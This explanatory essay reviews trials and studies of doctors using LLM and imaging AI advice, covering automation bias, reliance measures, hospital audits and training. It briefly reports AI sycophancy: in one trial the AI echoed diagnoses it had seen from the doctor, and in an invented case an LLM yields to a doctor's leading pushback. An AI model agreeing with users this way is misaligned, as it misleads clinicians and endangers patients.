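*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial of LLM advice to doctors, now mainly of historical interest because it tested GPT-4 in late 2023. The researchers randomly assigned 50 US doctors to use either their usual resources, such as Google and the reference site UpToDate, or those resources plus GPT-4. Each doctor had an hour for up to six vignettes based on real patients. The cases had never been published, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data.

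The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, access to GPT-4 added 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on the same cases.

The scoring may have favoured GPT-4. For each case, doctors had to list three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. The lists of diagnoses and findings carried 15 of the 19 points. An LLM can write out all its reasons in seconds, while a doctor with ten minutes per case may leave out some she knows. The researchers had also refined the prompts they gave GPT-4, whereas the doctors received no training in how to prompt it.

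Goh and colleagues suggested that better questions might have helped the doctors. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, they also proposed that doctors might have stuck with their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them, but the trial tested none of these explanations.

Goh and colleagues' second trial, published in 2025 after a preprint titled *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, tested management decisions, meaning what to do next for a patient. In the trial, 92 doctors worked through five vignettes. Half of the doctors used GPT-4, and the researchers scored all the answers against criteria an expert panel had agreed on. GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2), according to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. Doctors who used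 it also spent about two minutes longer on each case, and some of the gain may have come from the extra thought.

In the second trial, doctors who used GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone, with median scores of 41% and 42%. The median for doctors working without it was 34%. Because the two trials used different tasks and scoring, they can't show why doctors gained in one and not the other, but they do show that the result for diagnosis doesn't apply every time doctors use LLMs.

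### Consulting the AI before or after forming a view

Doctors should find it easier to notice when the AI is wrong if they form their own view first, though consulting the AI first may save time and lead them to consider diagnoses they would have missed. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders in a randomised trial of 70 US doctors between December 2024 and January 2025, using the same six vignettes and scoring as Goh and colleagues' first trial.

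The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to make its own assessment, compare it with the doctor's and criticise both. One group of doctors consulted it from the start. The other group first answered using conventional resources, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, and revised or kept those answers.

Doctors who consulted the AI first averaged 85%, and those who consulted it second averaged 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The doctors who consulted it second had averaged 75% on their first answers, which they gave without AI. Because this baseline comes from the same doctors rather than a separate control group, some of their improvement may have come from looking at the case again. The AI alone scored 87% in the main analysis (90% in the paper's abstract), which was not significantly different from either group.

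Whether doctors consulted the AI first or second made more difference to their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would affect a patient. Doctors who consulted it first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on these parts. Among those who consulted it second, the score for these parts rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Nearly all the doctors said the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their list of diagnoses, so greater confidence was poor evidence of greater accuracy.

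These results favour consulting the AI first only if it is usually right, as it was on these vignettes, because a doctor who adopts its answers will then score well even without checking them. The judgement she formed before seeing the AI's answer is most valuable when the AI is wrong, which researchers study separately by giving doctors deliberately wrong advice.

The trial also revealed a problem with asking the AI for a second opinion. The AI had instructions to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but it didn't reliably do so. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it had not. Agreement from an AI that has seen the doctor's answers is therefore not independent confirmation.

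A better sequence is to write down one's own view, open a new conversation, give the AI the findings without that view, and then compare the two. Its benefit is a reasonable inference, but the trial did not test it, since neither group worked this way. In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, some German trainees in general practice described a similar approach, forming their own ideas first and then using an LLM to check them. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Resisting persuasion may be difficult, though. In Everett and colleagues' trial, 14 of the 43 doctors who consulted the AI second never discussed the case with it, but all 14 changed an answer after reading its response.

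### If the AI alone scores higher, should a doctor review its answers?

The table shows the scores from the vignette trials. The scores from Everett and colleagues are averages and the rest are medians, so the rows are not comparable.

| Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with GPT-4 | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (Goh and colleagues) | 74% | 76% | 92% (GPT-4) |
| Diagnosis (Everett and colleagues) | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 87% (GPT-4) |
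| Management (Brodeur and colleagues, using the earlier trial's results for doctors) | 34% | 41% | 42% (GPT-4), 89% (o1-preview) |

The last score comes from *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), the Harvard-led study of OpenAI's o1-preview. On the management vignettes, o1-preview scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 or the doctors who had used GPT-4. Nobody has reported how doctors score on these vignettes with o1-preview's help.

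The same study also compared o1, the full version of the model, with two senior doctors on 76 real cases from a Boston emergency department. They diagnosed each patient from the records at three points in the stay. Two other doctors graded the answers and could rarely tell which came from an AI. At triage, when the least information was available, o1 gave the right diagnosis or one very close to it in 51 cases, compared with 42 and 38 for the two doctors. By admission, the gap had narrowed, with 62 cases for o1 and 60 and 53 for the doctors.

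A 2024 preprint by Brodeur and colleagues called the AI's performance "superhuman", a word missing from the published paper's title. The results are impressive, but the study compared o1 with only two doctors and gave it only text. In another part of the study, o1-preview was not significantly better than doctors at listing dangerous diagnoses that must not be missed. OpenAI has since replaced both models with newer ones.

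Other tests of LLMs working alone are less favourable. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 LLMs on 29 vignettes. The models did worst at differential diagnosis (listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms) and better at naming the final diagnosis and managing the patient. Clinicians most often need a differential diagnosis at the start, before test results can narrow it down.

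As AI becomes more accurate, a doctor reviewing its answers has to be more selective about overruling it if her review is to improve accuracy. If an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and she corrects five of its ten errors, her review improves accuracy only if she overrules fewer than five of the 90 correct answers. If a better AI is right in 98 cases and she corrects one of its two errors, overruling just one correct answer cancels the benefit.

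Counting all errors equally may understate the value of having a doctor review the AI's answers. If she overrides a recommendation to send home a patient with a heart attack, and her mistaken overrides lead only to a few extra blood tests, patients are safer even if the total number of errors has risen. Overrides can also reduce the number of errors while making patients less safe. To detect either outcome, a hospital needs to record which answers doctors changed and what happened to the patients, not just overall accuracy.

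Doctors and AI might do better together because they have different information. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that a reader who combined the two perfectly would have an area under the curve of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. The radiologists didn't achieve that gain, and in none of the LLM trials did doctors with AI score higher than the AI alone. Joint work is still a promising idea, but these experiments have not shown that it is better than using the AI alone.

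Agarwal and colleagues argue for dividing the cases between the AI and radiologists instead. In their calculations for cloudy patches on chest X-rays, the AI mostly reads the cases in which it is confident, and radiologists read those in which it is uncertain. The best division depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis. If a miss costs less than about $100, a radiologist's $10 reading is rarely worth paying for, and the AI should read nearly everything. If a miss is costly enough, radiologists should read about half of the cases, most of them without seeing the AI's estimate.

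This result depends on the mistakes radiologists made in combining the evidence. If they had combined it correctly, it would have been best to show them the AI's estimate in every case they read. Better training might therefore weaken the argument for dividing cases. The calculations also leave out the possibility that radiologists may read cases differently when they know they receive only the difficult ones.

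Dividing cases by confidence also requires confidence figures that match how often the AI is right. A hospital can check the probabilities from image software against thousands of past scans. The percentage an LLM writes in its answer is a much poorer basis for deciding which cases don't need a doctor's review. Agarwal and colleagues don't claim that their result applies to generative AI.

Vignettes make all these comparisons easier for the AI than real practice would be, because someone has already interviewed and examined the patient, chosen which findings to include and written them up clearly. Goh and colleagues warned against concluding from their trial that LLMs should diagnose without a doctor's oversight. Brodeur and colleagues' emergency cases came from unedited records, which is more realistic, but clinicians had still gathered the information. Emergency doctors also spend much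 of their effort on decisions that a diagnosis score doesn't measure, such as who needs treatment first and who can go home.

This evidence best supports having the doctor concentrate on information the AI doesn't have. She can check whether the record is accurate, ask the patient about what is missing and notice how ill they look. If she only reconsiders the same written facts, her opinion may be less accurate than the AI's and share many of its errors.

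### One case and two doctors

In this invented case, a 64-year-old man comes to an emergency department with two days of breathlessness, a mild fever and a sharp pain in the right side of his chest when he breathes in. An X-ray shows a small shadow at the base of the right lung. His referral letter begins with "probable pneumonia" and, near the end, lists a knee replacement from three weeks ago. A recent operation raises the risk of a clot in the lung, which can cause all of his symptoms and the shadow.

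Dr Shaw, the less skilled user, reads the first line of the letter and types: "64-year-old with pneumonia, fever and a shadow on X-ray. Which antibiotic?" The LLM recommends an antibiotic and refers to the patient's pneumonia. She takes this as a second opinion supporting her diagnosis, although the LLM has only repeated what she told it.

Later she pastes in the whole letter for a summary, and the LLM adds that the patient may have a pulmonary embolism. She replies that he has a fever and a shadow, so surely it is pneumonia. The LLM agrees that pneumonia is more likely, and she sends him to a ward with antibiotics. On a busier night she might have accepted the embolism just as readily and started a blood thinner without a scan. Either way, she would have chosen a diagnosis without finding out why she and the LLM disagreed.

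Dr Mensah, the more skilled user, also overlooks the operation at first. Before opening the LLM, she writes down a 70% chance of pneumonia and a 10% chance of a clot, with her reasons. She then starts a new conversation and pastes in the findings and the letter, leaving out the letter's words "probable pneumonia". She asks what could explain the illness and for the evidence for and against each possibility.

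The LLM ranks a clot first. Dr Mensah goes through its reasons rather than averaging its ranking with hers. She has already taken the breathlessness, the pain and the shadow into account, but the knee operation is new to her, so she asks the patient, who confirms it.

Suppose that among patients with his symptoms, a recent operation is three times as common in those with a clot as in those without. His odds of having a clot go from 1:9 to 3:9, and his risk from 10% to 25%. She doesn't raise it further to account for the LLM's ranking, because the operation was the only evidence the LLM added to hers. A 25% risk of a condition that can kill is easily enough to justify a CT scan of the lung arteries, so she orders one and treats the possible pneumonia in the meantime. She doesn't have to decide whether she or the LLM is the better diagnostician, because the scan can show whether he has a clot.

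If the patient had said that the operation was three years ago and the letter was wrong, the main reason for the LLM's different answer would no longer have applied. Dr Mensah would have returned to her estimate of 10% and might have chosen a blood test that can help rule out a clot, rather than going straight to a scan.

If the disagreement ran the other way, and she suspected a clot while the LLM rated pneumonia more likely, she would still test for a clot unless the LLM cited a finding that made one much less likely. An unnecessary scan takes a few hours and exposes the patient to some radiation, while a missed clot could kill him. If her diagnosis still differed from the LLM's and no test could settle it, she would ask a senior colleague to see the patient, and would not mention either diagnosis until the colleague had formed a view.

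## Catching wrong advice and measuring over-reliance

To measure over-reliance, researchers need to know what each clinician would have decided without the advice and whether the advice was right. Some of the best-known experiments did not record what clinicians thought before seeing the advice, so their results are harder to interpret than they first appear.

### Two measures of reliance

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed two measures of reliance for experiments in which people answer alone, see the AI's advice and then answer again. Both measures leave out cases in which the first answer matched the advice. If a doctor suspects a clot, the software also flags one and she keeps her answer, nobody can tell whether she relied on the software or on her own judgment.

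Relative AI reliance covers the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was right:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by right advice

Relative self-reliance covers the cases in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong:

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice

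A perfect user of AI would score 100% on both measures. Low relative AI reliance means under-reliance, and low relative self-reliance means over-reliance.

In this invented example, a clinician judges 200 cases.

| First answer | AI's advice | Cases | What the clinician does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 130 | Keeps her answer | 130 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | Keeps her answer in 8, yields in 12 | 8 |
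| Wrong | Right | 40 | Accepts the advice in 30, rejects it in 10 | 30 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Stays wrong | 0 |

Her relative AI reliance is 30 out of 40, or 75%, and her relative self-reliance is 8 out of 20, or 40%. Her accuracy rises from 150 right answers to 168, or from 75% to 84%. A department that looked only at accuracy might not notice that she gave up a right answer in 12 of the 20 cases where the advice was wrong. The advice led her to correct 30 errors and make 12 new ones. Her patients would be worse off overall, despite the gain in accuracy, if each new error were more than two and a half times as harmful as each corrected one.

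Schemmer and colleagues set a stricter standard for "appropriate" reliance, which requires the person with the AI to be more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. The software in this example is right in 170 cases, so the clinician falls just short. She would have met the standard if she had kept three more of her right answers.

Researchers often use a simpler measure, the share of wrong suggestions that people end up agreeing with. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with doctors training in radiology, classed any answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias.

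If the clinician and the software made the same mistake in all ten cases where both were wrong, this measure would count 22 errors of over-reliance in the example rather than 12, even though she would have made ten of them without any advice.

A perfect score on both measures is rarely possible. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that people can learn, from random errors, which don't. If software often mistakes blurred vessels for clots, a radiologist can learn to look twice at blurred vessels. If nothing distinguishes the software's errors from its correct answers, she does best to follow either the software or her own judgment, whichever is more accurate on average. Researchers also disagree about what to measure. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes three main approaches and finds little research on whether they are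 valid across fields.

### Doctors given flawed advice from GPT-4o

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues in Lahore ran the most direct test of whether doctors catch an LLM's errors. Their trial took place in Pakistan from 20 June to 15 August 2025, and *NEJM AI* published it in 2026. The figures here come from the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

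All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, with access to GPT-4o's recommendations and conventional resources. The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to see the recommendations unmodified. For the other 22, they inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. Doctors could ignore the recommendations, but about 70% in each group consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician.

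The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes scoring much like that in Goh and colleagues' diagnosis trial. Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group each came from.

Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed-recommendation group, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

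These averages include the three vignettes in which both groups saw sound advice. If the errors had no effect on those three, the loss on the three vignettes with flawed advice was about 28 points. It was probably larger among the doctors who read the recommendations.

But not all of that loss is over-reliance. The trial had no group working without AI, so it compared wrong advice with right advice. Suppose doctors would have scored 75% on a vignette alone, 85% with right advice and 57% with wrong advice. The gap between the two kinds of advice is 28 points, but wrong advice lowered the doctors' own score by only 18. The other 10 points are the improvement they would have gained from right advice. Nobody can separate these two effects in the trial's data because the doctors didn't record an answer before seeing the advice.

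A simulation with 223 health professionals did include a baseline, and wrong AI recommendations pushed their diagnostic accuracy well below it, according to a summary in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Some of the loss in the Pakistani trial was therefore probably due to over-reliance, though how much is unknown.

The trial also can't show whether AI training helps, because every doctor in it had been trained. Untrained doctors might have lost 14 points too, or 25. To find out, researchers would need to give flawed and error-free advice to both trained and untrained doctors and compare the losses. The trial does show that 20 hours of training did not make these doctors immune to flawed advice. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the result depends less on the model's accuracy than on how doctors respond to plausible mistakes.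 *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) later tested ways of prompting doctors to be more careful.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

The best-known experiment on automation bias in medicine, published by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in 2023, predates the use of LLMs on the wards. In it, 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms and rated them on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram is. They believed that a newly developed AI product was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence in the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

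*Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

All three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so their results on those mammograms do not show who was checking it. Experience helped when the suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of those mammograms wrong. As in the Pakistani trial, the study compared wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, so the differences overstate the harm done by the wrong suggestions alone. The readings also did not affect patients, and radiologists may check more carefully when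 their readings do.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which researchers attributed the same wrong advice either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to accept advice when unsure.

Later studies have used other images and real software. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery, on brain scans. They read the scans both with and without AI, which gives the unaided baseline that Dratsch's comparison lacks. When the AI had marked a harmless variation as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately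 experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Experience protected these readers better than it had protected Dratsch's, but each group was so small that one unusually careful or careless reader could have changed the results.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when software misses a cancer. Ten readers from England's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with a commercial AI product that marks suspicious areas. The researchers tracked the readers' eye movements both times.

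The software had missed the cancer in 14 of the mammograms. On these, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The readers also fixed their gaze on points in the image slightly less often with AI, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. That change is small compared with the fall in sensitivity, so they may have looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them because the software had not marked them.

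False marks had the opposite effect. On 14 mammograms without cancer that the software had wrongly marked, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these mammograms, where the software gave three areas suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it without AI, and two did with AI. The low scores may have reassured them. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) concluded that readers handled false marks well, which is generous, because the typical reader still wrongly recalled about six in ten of these women.

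A reader can check a false mark and reject it, but to catch a cancer the software missed, she has to search the whole image as if the software were not there. *Augmentation or erosion?* proposes a similar explanation for why AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. An endoscopist can check a marked spot in a moment, but checking a suggested diagnosis takes much of the reasoning needed to reach one. This is still a hypothesis, though *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

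### Why experiments contain so many errors

In all these experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than most clinicians would tolerate. It was wrong in 30% of Dratsch's test cases and 47% of Taib and colleagues' mammograms. In the Pakistani trial, it was wrong in at least half of the vignettes for the doctors who received flawed advice. Researchers add errors, or select cases the AI got wrong, to save time. If the AI were wrong in 2% of cases, a radiologist would have to read 600 cases to see 12 errors, and Dratsch's 27 radiologists would have needed 16,200 readings in total.

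Disease is also far more common in test sets than in real clinics. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) used equal numbers of mammograms with and without cancer in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, which was designed to examine how high prevalence and AI support affect radiologists. In a large Swedish screening trial described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, standard reading found about five cancers per 1,000 women.

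A high error rate in a study can make AI look harmful when it would normally help. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The software was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was wrong on half. Participants who received its advice without explanations had a relative AI reliance of 30% and a relative self-reliance of 72%. Their accuracy went from 55.5% before the advice to 53.9% after it.

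If the same participants had behaved the same way with the software at its usual 86% accuracy, their own accuracy would have risen to about 65%, solely because they would have received less wrong advice. This assumes that the software's errors were equally common among the reviews they had judged correctly and those they had judged incorrectly.

### Why rarer errors may be harder to catch

But people might behave differently when errors are rare. A radiologist who has seen 200 right suggestions in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be right, and less reason to check it. She also has few chances to learn what the errors look like. Dratsch and colleagues used ten correct suggestions to build participants' confidence, while a clinician who uses accurate software every day may see thousands.

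Research on visual search supports this concern. In a 2005 paper in *Nature*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They were not radiologists and had no AI, so the figures don't apply directly to clinicians using it, but software errors are also rare, so clinicians may be more likely to miss them.

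Missed cancers are especially rare errors. In the earlier breast screening example, ten of 1,000 women had cancer, and the test missed one of them but wrongly flagged 89 healthy women. A radiologist who read 5,000 such mammograms a year would see about 445 false flags and only five missed cancers, so she would get plenty of practice at dismissing false flags but almost none at finding cancers the software had missed. This might help explain why the readers in Taib and colleagues' study coped better with false marks than with missing ones.

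Rarer errors can still mean less harm overall. If the clinician would have been right without the software whenever it is wrong, the number of right answers she loses is the number of cases × the software's error rate × the share of wrong outputs she follows. The figures below are invented.

| Software wrong in | Clinician follows the error in | Right answers lost per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of cases | 40% | 120 |
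| 10% of cases | 60% | 60 |
| 2% of cases | 80% | 16 |
| 2% of cases | 100% | 20 |

From the first row to the third, the clinician becomes worse at catching errors, but she loses fewer right answers because there are fewer errors to catch. The last row shows the worst case for software that is wrong 2% of the time: she follows every error, and still loses only 20 right answers. If she already follows 40% of errors, cutting the error rate to less than 40% of its previous level will reduce the number she follows, however inattentive she becomes.

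The total harm also depends on how serious the remaining errors are. Losing 16 answers would harm patients as much as losing 120 if each one did seven and a half times as much damage. That could happen if a vendor eliminated many false flags but left the missed cancers. A patient who gets a wrong output is also in more danger than before, because the clinician is now twice as likely to follow it. Hospitals should therefore rely less on clinicians to catch the remaining errors as the software becomes more accurate.

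### What a hospital can measure

Over-reliance also occurs outside experiments. In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, Khumalo and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 18 cancer care professionals and one developer of medical AI. Most welcomed the tools, but the drawbacks that emerged included over-reliance and less critical review of results. In the statement *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies warn that automation bias can weaken readers' oversight. A hospital cannot learn from either source how often over-reliance occurs in its own departments.

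The override rate, the share of outputs that clinicians reject, is the easiest figure to collect, but it is also easy to misread. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that a rate near zero may mean that clinicians accept everything, but it may also mean that the software is accurate, the cases are simple or the workflow leaves no room to disagree. A high rate may reflect careful checking or fatigue from too many alerts.

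Clinicians with the same override rate can differ widely in accuracy. The clinician with 200 cases rejected the advice 18 times, ten times wrongly and eight times rightly. Her override rate was 9% if she and the software made the same mistake in the ten cases where both were wrong. Two other clinicians with the same first answers and the same advice could also have rejected it 18 times. One who was right every time would finish with an accuracy of 94%. One who rejected right advice all 18 times and accepted all the wrong advice that contradicted her would finish with 76%.

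Reviewing overrides more closely would not catch over-reliance, because a clinician who over-relies on the software ends up agreeing with it. If a hospital examined only the 18 cases in which the first clinician disagreed with the software, it would find every instance of under-reliance but miss all 12 of her lost answers.

Blinded review can find those errors. Specialists re-examine a random sample of cases, including ones in which the clinician and the software agreed, without seeing either answer. Seeing the software's suggestion might mislead them too. Where possible, the hospital should also compare the answers with later evidence, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan. A random sample of 60 of the 182 cases in which the first clinician and the software agreed would contain about seven wrong answers. In about four of those, she would have switched from a right answer to a wrong one after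 seeing the advice, and in about three, she would already have been wrong before seeing it.

To tell these apart, the hospital needs her first answers. In a random sample of cases, perhaps one in 20 to limit the extra work, it could ask clinicians to record an answer before they see the output. It could then calculate both of Schemmer and colleagues' measures using data from real patients. But recording an answer may make clinicians think harder than usual, so the results may be better than in ordinary practice.

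Real errors may be too rare for this to work quickly. A hospital can add seeded cases, meaning past cases with known outcomes and wrong AI output. Airport security does something similar by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. Seeded cases should never involve wrong advice about a current patient, and the hospital has to keep them out of real records. Invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, so the software's own past errors make better material. The set should include both missed findings and false flags, since readers may catch one kind much more often than the other.

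The Pakistani trial lacked a baseline, which a hospital can get by showing each seeded case to some clinicians with the wrong output and to others with no output. If 80% of readings are correct without the output and 50% are correct with it, the wrong output has lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points. About 40 readings of each kind would usually be enough to detect a difference that large. Ten radiologists could provide them by reading eight seeded cases each, four with the output and four without.

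The results would be much less informative about any one radiologist. If she kept her right answer in eight of 20 cases with wrong advice, her relative self-reliance would be 40%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 19% to 64%. A hospital should therefore use seeded cases mainly to assess a department or a tool, rather than to rank its staff. Frequent seeding may also make clinicians more watchful, which is good for patients, but the measured rate would then no longer describe their usual behaviour.

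Asking clinicians why they changed an answer also helps. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents this after they had revised their readings of mammograms. Some who changed the BI-RADS category said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others said they trusted it more than their own first judgement. Residents who changed only their confidence mainly cited trust in the AI. A resident who only became more confident may not have looked at the image again, and so may lack the new evidence that comes from noticing an overlooked shadow.

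Clinicians could record such reasons in the patient's notes. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 *BMJ* article in which Daniel Sokol recommends that doctors be able to give reasons for accepting or rejecting AI advice beyond the fact that the AI gave it. Sokol also reports that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI use may have played a part. Claims come too late and too rarely to measure over-reliance, but a written reason shows reviewers what the doctor checked at the time. For LLM advice, the hospital also has to save the text the doctor saw, because asking the same question again may produce a different answer.

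## Training clinicians to use AI

A hospital that finds over-reliance on AI in its own data will probably consider training first. In the West Health-Gallup survey, only a fifth of US clinicians had received formal training in AI. Training can aim to teach clinicians how the systems work, give them practice with a particular tool, or help them detect its errors. Success at one aim doesn't guarantee success at the others. For example, a radiologist may understand calibration and know how to operate her software, yet still miss cancers it doesn't mark.

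### How much clinicians need to know about AI

For *Assessing AI Awareness and Identifying Essential Competencies* (2024), Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues interviewed 38 lecturers, clinicians, students, AI experts and administrators in Tübingen, Germany, about what medical schools should teach. The interviewees raised topics including data literacy, ethics, privacy, using software and interpreting test results. They disagreed about whether programming was essential, optional or unnecessary. The interviews ran from August 2022 to March 2023, when few doctors had used an LLM.

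Most clinicians don't need to program. A doctor can apply a treatment threshold, or notice that her patient is younger than anyone the model was tested on, without writing code. *Bridging the Implementation Gap in Medical AI Education* similarly argues that clinicians who teach need to know how developers build and validate a model, what its performance figures mean and when someone is using it on the wrong patients, but don't need to become data scientists.

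There is little evidence that such knowledge changes decisions. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Xin and colleagues in which 372 senior medical students used image software and decision support under supervision during 12 months of hospital rotations. Students who engaged more with the AI later reported higher AI literacy, and those with higher literacy also tended to score higher for critical thinking. But these were self-ratings, which don't show whether the students caught more errors.

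### The European endoscopy curriculum

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy published its AI curriculum, *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues), in December 2025. A task force of 25 members searched the literature, found no prospective studies to grade, and drafted six statements based on expert opinion. All six reached the required 80% agreement in the first round of anonymous voting.

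| Stage | Statement, in brief | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Before adoption | Users need basic competence in standard endoscopy | 93% |
| Before adoption | Users need a basic understanding of AI concepts | 90% |
| Before adoption | Courses should include practice with approved systems | 99% |
| Training | Users should know the biases that affect work with AI | 93% |
| Training | Users should learn not to rely on AI alone | 97% |
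| Independent use | Departments should monitor quality before, during and after adoption | 92% |

A basic understanding of AI includes how algorithms learn, why data quality matters, how to read performance figures and where systems fail. Mori and colleagues suspect that experience with a specific tool may matter more than this theoretical knowledge.

Two of the biases lead to under-reliance. In algorithm aversion, a user who has seen the software make a mistake disregards its later output, even when it is right. In conservatism bias, a user keeps an established belief despite new information. Mori and colleagues recommend five measures to reduce automation bias. One is training on the specific product, but most of the others concern the product's design, such as fewer false alarms and a simpler display.

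The curriculum's main text sets no training hours or pass mark, so two hospitals could follow it and train their staff very differently. The closest it comes to an assessment is monitoring quality indicators such as the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth. If the rate falls, the hospital can consider withdrawing the software. But an endoscopist's ADR may rise because the software finds growths she would have missed, even as she overlooks more of those it doesn't mark, and a department that monitored only the ADR wouldn't notice that she was overlooking them.

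Mori and colleagues acknowledge that they knew of no study, in endoscopy or elsewhere, that had tested training in how to interact with AI. They also make no recommendation on whether trainees should start with AI or learn basic endoscopy first. Several of the main authors have received fees from companies that sell endoscopy equipment or AI.

### Supervising a trainee who has used an LLM

Much medical training takes place in short conversations about a patient. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025), a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, offers supervisors a structure for these conversations when the trainee has consulted an AI. It cites a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed an LLM's wrong answers to clinical scenarios.

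They call the structure DEFT-AI, for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and a recommendation on AI use. In *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, Hill describes what the supervisor does at each step. Suppose Dr Shaw, who asked an LLM which antibiotic to give for "pneumonia" and overlooked a recent knee operation, is a trainee presenting the case.

- Diagnosis: the supervisor asks what she thought before she opened the LLM and what she typed. Her question turns out to have contained the diagnosis.
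- Evidence: she lists the findings for and against pneumonia and says whether she opened any sources. Going back to the letter, she finds the operation.
- Feedback: she works out where her reasoning and the LLM's diverged, and which was right.
- Teaching: the supervisor explains that recent surgery raises the risk of a clot, and that a leading question invites agreement.
- Recommendation: they agree that next time she will write down her own list of diagnoses before consulting the LLM.

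The recommendation can also determine which tasks the trainee gives to the AI. Medical Brief reports that the review contrasts "centaur" and "cyborg" ways of working. A centaur divides the work with the AI, for example by having it draft a discharge letter but making the diagnosis alone. A cyborg goes back and forth with the AI throughout a task.

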